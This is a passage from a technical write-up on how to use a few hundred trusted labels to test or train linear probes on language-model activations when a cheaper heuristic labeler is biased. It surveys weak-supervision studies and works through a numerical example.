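A linear probe trained on the 300 trusted labels will usually get all of them right, including those where the labeler is wrong. So c measured on those examples will usually be 0, even if the probe copies the labeler everywhere else.

Choosing between probes biases the result less, but in the same direction. Suppose 20 candidates each repeat 50% of the labeler's mistakes, and the trusted set contains 30 such mistakes. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the candidates' results were independent, the best one would appear to repeat about 33%. With 300 such mistakes, it would appear to repeat about 45%. Real candidates tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the bias smaller.

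McKenzie and colleagues used separate data to choose a type of probe and to test it. They chose the type with the highest average AUROC on their development data (above 0.95), but another type scored slightly higher on the test data.

Cross-validation uses every label for both training and testing. It splits the 300 labels into five parts, trains a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. The resulting score describes probes trained on 240 labels, not the final probe. If researchers also use the same splits to choose the settings, the score for the chosen settings is again too high. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained probes on as few as one positive example, avoided this problem in their main experiments by fixing the settings in advance.

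### Choosing a model or training one

Researchers in weak supervision, the study of training on heuristic labels, have mostly used trusted labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how much the field's methods depend on those labels. They compared five methods on eight text datasets, fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on labels that often came from simple rules.

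Every method beat the heuristic labels it was trained on when its settings were chosen using trusted validation labels. When heuristic validation labels were used instead, the methods barely beat their training labels, and choosing settings at random worked just as well.

The trusted labels helped even more as training data than as validation data. On most of the classification datasets, a model trained directly on trusted labels needed only 10 to 20 per class to match COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, which used the same labels only for validation. For finding names in text, the directly trained model needed 50 labeled sentences on one dataset and 400 on another. Those 400 equaled about 0.3% of the number of sentences with heuristic labels.

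Another option is to train on the heuristic labels first and then continue on the trusted ones. When Zhu and colleagues added this second stage to three of the methods, the simplest did at least as well as the more elaborate ones. With 50 trusted labels per class, training on heuristic labels first improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

The second stage works mainly because some trusted labels contradict the heuristic ones. Zhu and colleagues varied how often the two agreed in the trusted set. Results were best at around 50% agreement and much worse above 70%. If the heuristic labeler is 90% accurate, its labels will match the trusted ones on about 90% of a random sample, so a random sample makes a poor trusted set.

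### When heuristic labels keep paying

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the datasets in that study were too easy. They looked for the crossover, the number of trusted labels at which training on those labels alone works as well as training on both trusted and heuristic labels. Xu and colleagues measured a similar point for their medical images, which BiomedCLIP labeled.

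| Study | Task | Trusted labels at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four of six older text datasets | Under 200 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bank customers' questions, 77 types | Over 1,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Product reviews, 31 categories | Over 1,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Relations between chemicals and proteins | About 800, or 1,600 with better rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | Contract sentences, 8 types of unfair term or none | Not reached with 200 |
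| Xu and colleagues | Skin lesions | 20 to 50 |
| Xu and colleagues | Lymph-node tissue | About 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 250 to 500 |

The two text studies' results are closer than their titles suggest. With 77 question types, 1,000 labels come to about 13 per type, close to the 10 to 20 that Zhu and colleagues found. A probe for a yes-or-no property has only two classes, so it could reach its crossover with few labels if both classes are common.

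The contract dataset is a better guide for rare properties. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so 200 random labels contain fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. Training on those 200 labels alone gave an F1 of 0.35. Starting with heuristic labels raised it to 0.58 when the heuristics were combined by majority vote, but the triplet method described earlier gave 0.35, no real gain over the 200 labels alone.

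Zhang and colleagues also used 250 trusted labels to write their rules for the product reviews and 24 to write those for the contracts. The crossover counts don't seem to include these labels, so they somewhat overstate the savings.

In the medical study, adding heuristic labels made results worse once there were enough trusted labels. With 10 trusted labels for lymph-node tissue, adding 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels raised the AUROC from 0.579 to 0.846. With 5,000 trusted labels, adding the same 50,000 lowered it from 0.970 to 0.874. Every label counted equally in training, so BiomedCLIP's labels had ten times the total weight of the experts' labels. Training on heuristic labels first and trusted labels second seems to avoid this. With 1,607 trusted labels on the chemical relations, Zhang and colleagues got 82.0% accuracy with the heuristic stage and 81.6% without it.

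Xu and colleagues propose adding heuristic labels to the trusted training labels only if a model trained on the trusted labels alone scores below the labeler on a validation set. This rule needs only 10 to 50 trusted validation labels, and it correctly predicted whether heuristic labels would help in 39 of 42 cases.

### Dividing a budget

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) study how to divide a labeling budget between weak and trusted labels. In their main setting, a trusted label costs ten times as much as a weak one. A fine-tuned half-billion-parameter model produces the weak labels, and the student is Llama 3 8B. The student always trains on the weak labels first and the trusted ones second, skipping any stage that has no labels. Validation labels count toward the budget, which answers the main criticism from Zhu and colleagues.

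The table shows the best mix for each budget, averaged over three datasets. A trusted label costs 1 and a weak one 0.1.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose call the three regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. In the quantity-dominant regime, the budget is small and is best spent on weak labels. In the mixed regime, there are enough weak labels for training to level off, so additional money helps more when spent on trusted labels. For example, a budget of 257 buys about 1,200 weak labels and 135 trusted ones, with roughly half the money going to each. In the quality-dominant regime, the budget is large and trusted labels are sufficient by themselves.

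They also tried variations on the two-stage order:

- Putting two weakly labeled examples in every prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost.
- A version of OpenAI's confidence loss in the weak stage didn't help much.
- Buying trusted labels for the examples where the student was least certain after the weak stage helped at a budget of 257, raising accuracy from 77% to 79%.

Requesting trusted labels only where the student is uncertain could fail if the labeler's errors follow a pattern. A student that has learned to flag long answers may be confident about the long correct ones, so this method would rarely select them for labeling.

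The prices leave out the 8,000 true labels used to train the weak labeler, which a keyword rule or an off-the-shelf judge would not need. The trade-off between clean and noisy labels also depends on the task. On one dataset in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026), the two were equally good value when a clean label cost about three times as much as a noisy one. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), combining human labels with a language model's labels rarely beat using the human labels alone.

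### Training a probe on a few hundred labels

All of these experiments fine-tuned whole networks or trained image classifiers. Probes have less to learn, and for some properties a few hundred labels are nearly enough. In Checkervarty's experiments with synthetic conversations, probes for high-stakes situations improved little after 110 to 170 examples, while probes for instruction-following needed 350 or more.

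McKenzie and colleagues came closest to testing a probe trained on two sources of labels. They trained a probe on GPT-4o's synthetic examples, then trained it further on examples from the evaluation datasets. As few as 32 of these new examples improved the probe, and even with 256, it did better than a probe trained only on the new examples. But GPT-4o labeled both sets, so the new examples corrected for a difference in the kind of text, not for GPT-4o's mistakes.

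If trusted examples of one class are very scarce, adding many examples of the other class can help. With 1 to 10 positive examples, Tyagi and Heimersheim got better results from training on all the available negatives than from training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The average gain in AUROC for their best probes was 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 or more positives, the gain almost disappeared.

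The choice of which examples to give trusted labels also matters. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) refits only the last layer of a trained network, which amounts to training a new probe. It uses held-out data with equal numbers of every combination of class and shortcut, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This worked significantly better than refitting on the original training data. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and found that the refitted networks could still rely on shortcuts.

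### A bias that survives correction

Training on trusted labels can raise accuracy without removing a bias. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) trained nine networks to imitate people's ratings of online comments. They used the networks' average ratings as noisy labels for 878,620 comments and kept the human labels for another 46,232. The human-labeled comments were only 5% of the data, but still far more than most probe projects can collect.

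Training on the human labels alone gave an AUROC of about 0.942. Training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on the human ones gave about 0.949, regardless of how the first stage handled the noisy labels. When Nanda and colleagues used slightly better synthetic raters, the benefit of fine-tuning over mixing the labels fell from 0.006 to 0.001.

They then measured bias against 13 identity groups in three ways. Two were AUROCs, one computed within comments that mention a group and the other comparing harmless comments that mention it with toxic comments that don't. Both improved with fine-tuning, but any gain in accuracy would tend to improve them.

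The third measure, which does not depend on accuracy, uses pairs of harmless comments in which only one comment mentions the group. It is the percentage of pairs in which that comment gets the higher toxicity score. An unbiased classifier would get 50%. Every classifier in the study got between 67.7% and 68.2%, and the one trained only on human labels was the least biased by a small margin.

This bias must come mostly from the human labels or the pretrained network, not from the synthetic raters, because a classifier trained without their labels had almost as much of it. Nanda and colleagues call the human labels clean only because they are less biased than the synthetic ones. If a trusted set shares a bias with the labeler, it can't be used to correct that bias or to detect it in a test.

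### Using the probe as the labeler

A few hundred trusted labels can also train a probe that then labels a much larger dataset. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes on 500 pairs of replies, each labeled with the reply people preferred. The probes then labeled up to 50,000 more pairs for fine-tuning a language model.

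The obvious alternative is to ask the model which reply is better. The table shows how often each method agreed with the original labels on three preference datasets.

| Labeler | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B as its own judge | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Probe on the same model, 500 labels | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuned classifier on the same model, 500 labels | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
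| Qwen 3 14B as judge | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The small model's verdicts were no better than chance, even with an optimized prompt, but a probe could predict people's preferences from the model's activations. A much larger model was the better judge on two datasets. None of the judges did much better than chance on HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time.

Galatolo and Beloucif then used HH-RLHF to compare fine-tuning on the probe's labels with fine-tuning directly on the 500 original labels. A language-model judge preferred the probe-labeled version for four of five models, though the difference was tiny for one of them. For Qwen 3 14B, the probe-labeled version won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. Direct training overtook it between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels for four of the models, and by 1,000 for the fifth.

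Relabeling helps here because the final model writes replies, and training it takes far more examples than training a probe. Relabeling would do little for a second linear probe on the same activations, because that probe could reproduce all of the first probe's mistakes.

### Three hundred labels in the running example

Suppose the "wrong or long" labeler has labeled 10,000 answers in the usual proportions and wrongly flagged 1,000 that are long but correct. A random sample of 300 answers would contain about 30 of these.

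Checking only long answers raises the number of labeler errors to about 150 out of 300, because half of the long answers are correct. This rule takes no extra work to apply, and it produces the 50% agreement that worked best for Zhu and colleagues. If a simple rule can also find the correct long answers, all 300 will be labeler errors. With arithmetic problems, a program could pick out long answers that end in the right number, and people would only have to confirm them.

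The last column of the table shows the effect of replacing the heuristic labels with the 300 trusted ones in the training set of a difference-in-means probe. As before, **a** and **b** are the directions for wrongness and length. With no trusted labels, the threshold is 2.5.

| Answers checked | Labeler errors found | Margin on c if used for testing | \|**b**\|² needed for length to win if used for training, as a multiple of \|**a**\|² |
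|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 30 | 18 points | 2.6 |
| 300 long ones | 150 | 8 points | 3.1 |
| 300 long correct ones | 300 | 6 points | 3.8 |

For testing, the random sample supports the most conclusions, though it gives the least precise value of c. It also gives the labeler's error rate to within about 3 points, gives the probe's accuracy where the labeler is right, and can reveal mistakes that nobody suspected. The 300 long correct answers measure only how far the probe copies the labeler's bias against long answers.

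Those 300 answers alone are also unreliable for choosing between probes, because a probe that never flags anything would repeat none of the labeler's mistakes on them and get a perfect score. The comparison needs some wrong answers too, to check that each probe still catches errors.

In training, 300 trusted labels among 10,000 make little difference if every label counts equally. Giving the long correct answers more weight helps up to a point. At about 5.7 times the normal weight, length no longer affects the probe's direction. At 20 times, length counts toward correctness in the probe's score, and the probe would rank long wrong answers below short correct ones if |**b**|² were more than 2.9 times |**a**|². Finding the right weight takes additional trusted labels.

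Training on the random sample alone removes the labeler's bias without any weighting. Length is unrelated to correctness in these answers, so any correlation between them in the sample is due to chance, and |**b**|² would typically have to be more than 20 times |**a**|² for the probe to track length more than correctness. However, 300 examples give a noisy estimate of a direction with thousands of entries.

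Using the trusted labels to test the probe first makes sense, because a probe that already recovers the property needs no correction. If the test shows that the probe copies the labeler, the same labels can help train a corrected probe, but testing that probe requires new trusted labels.
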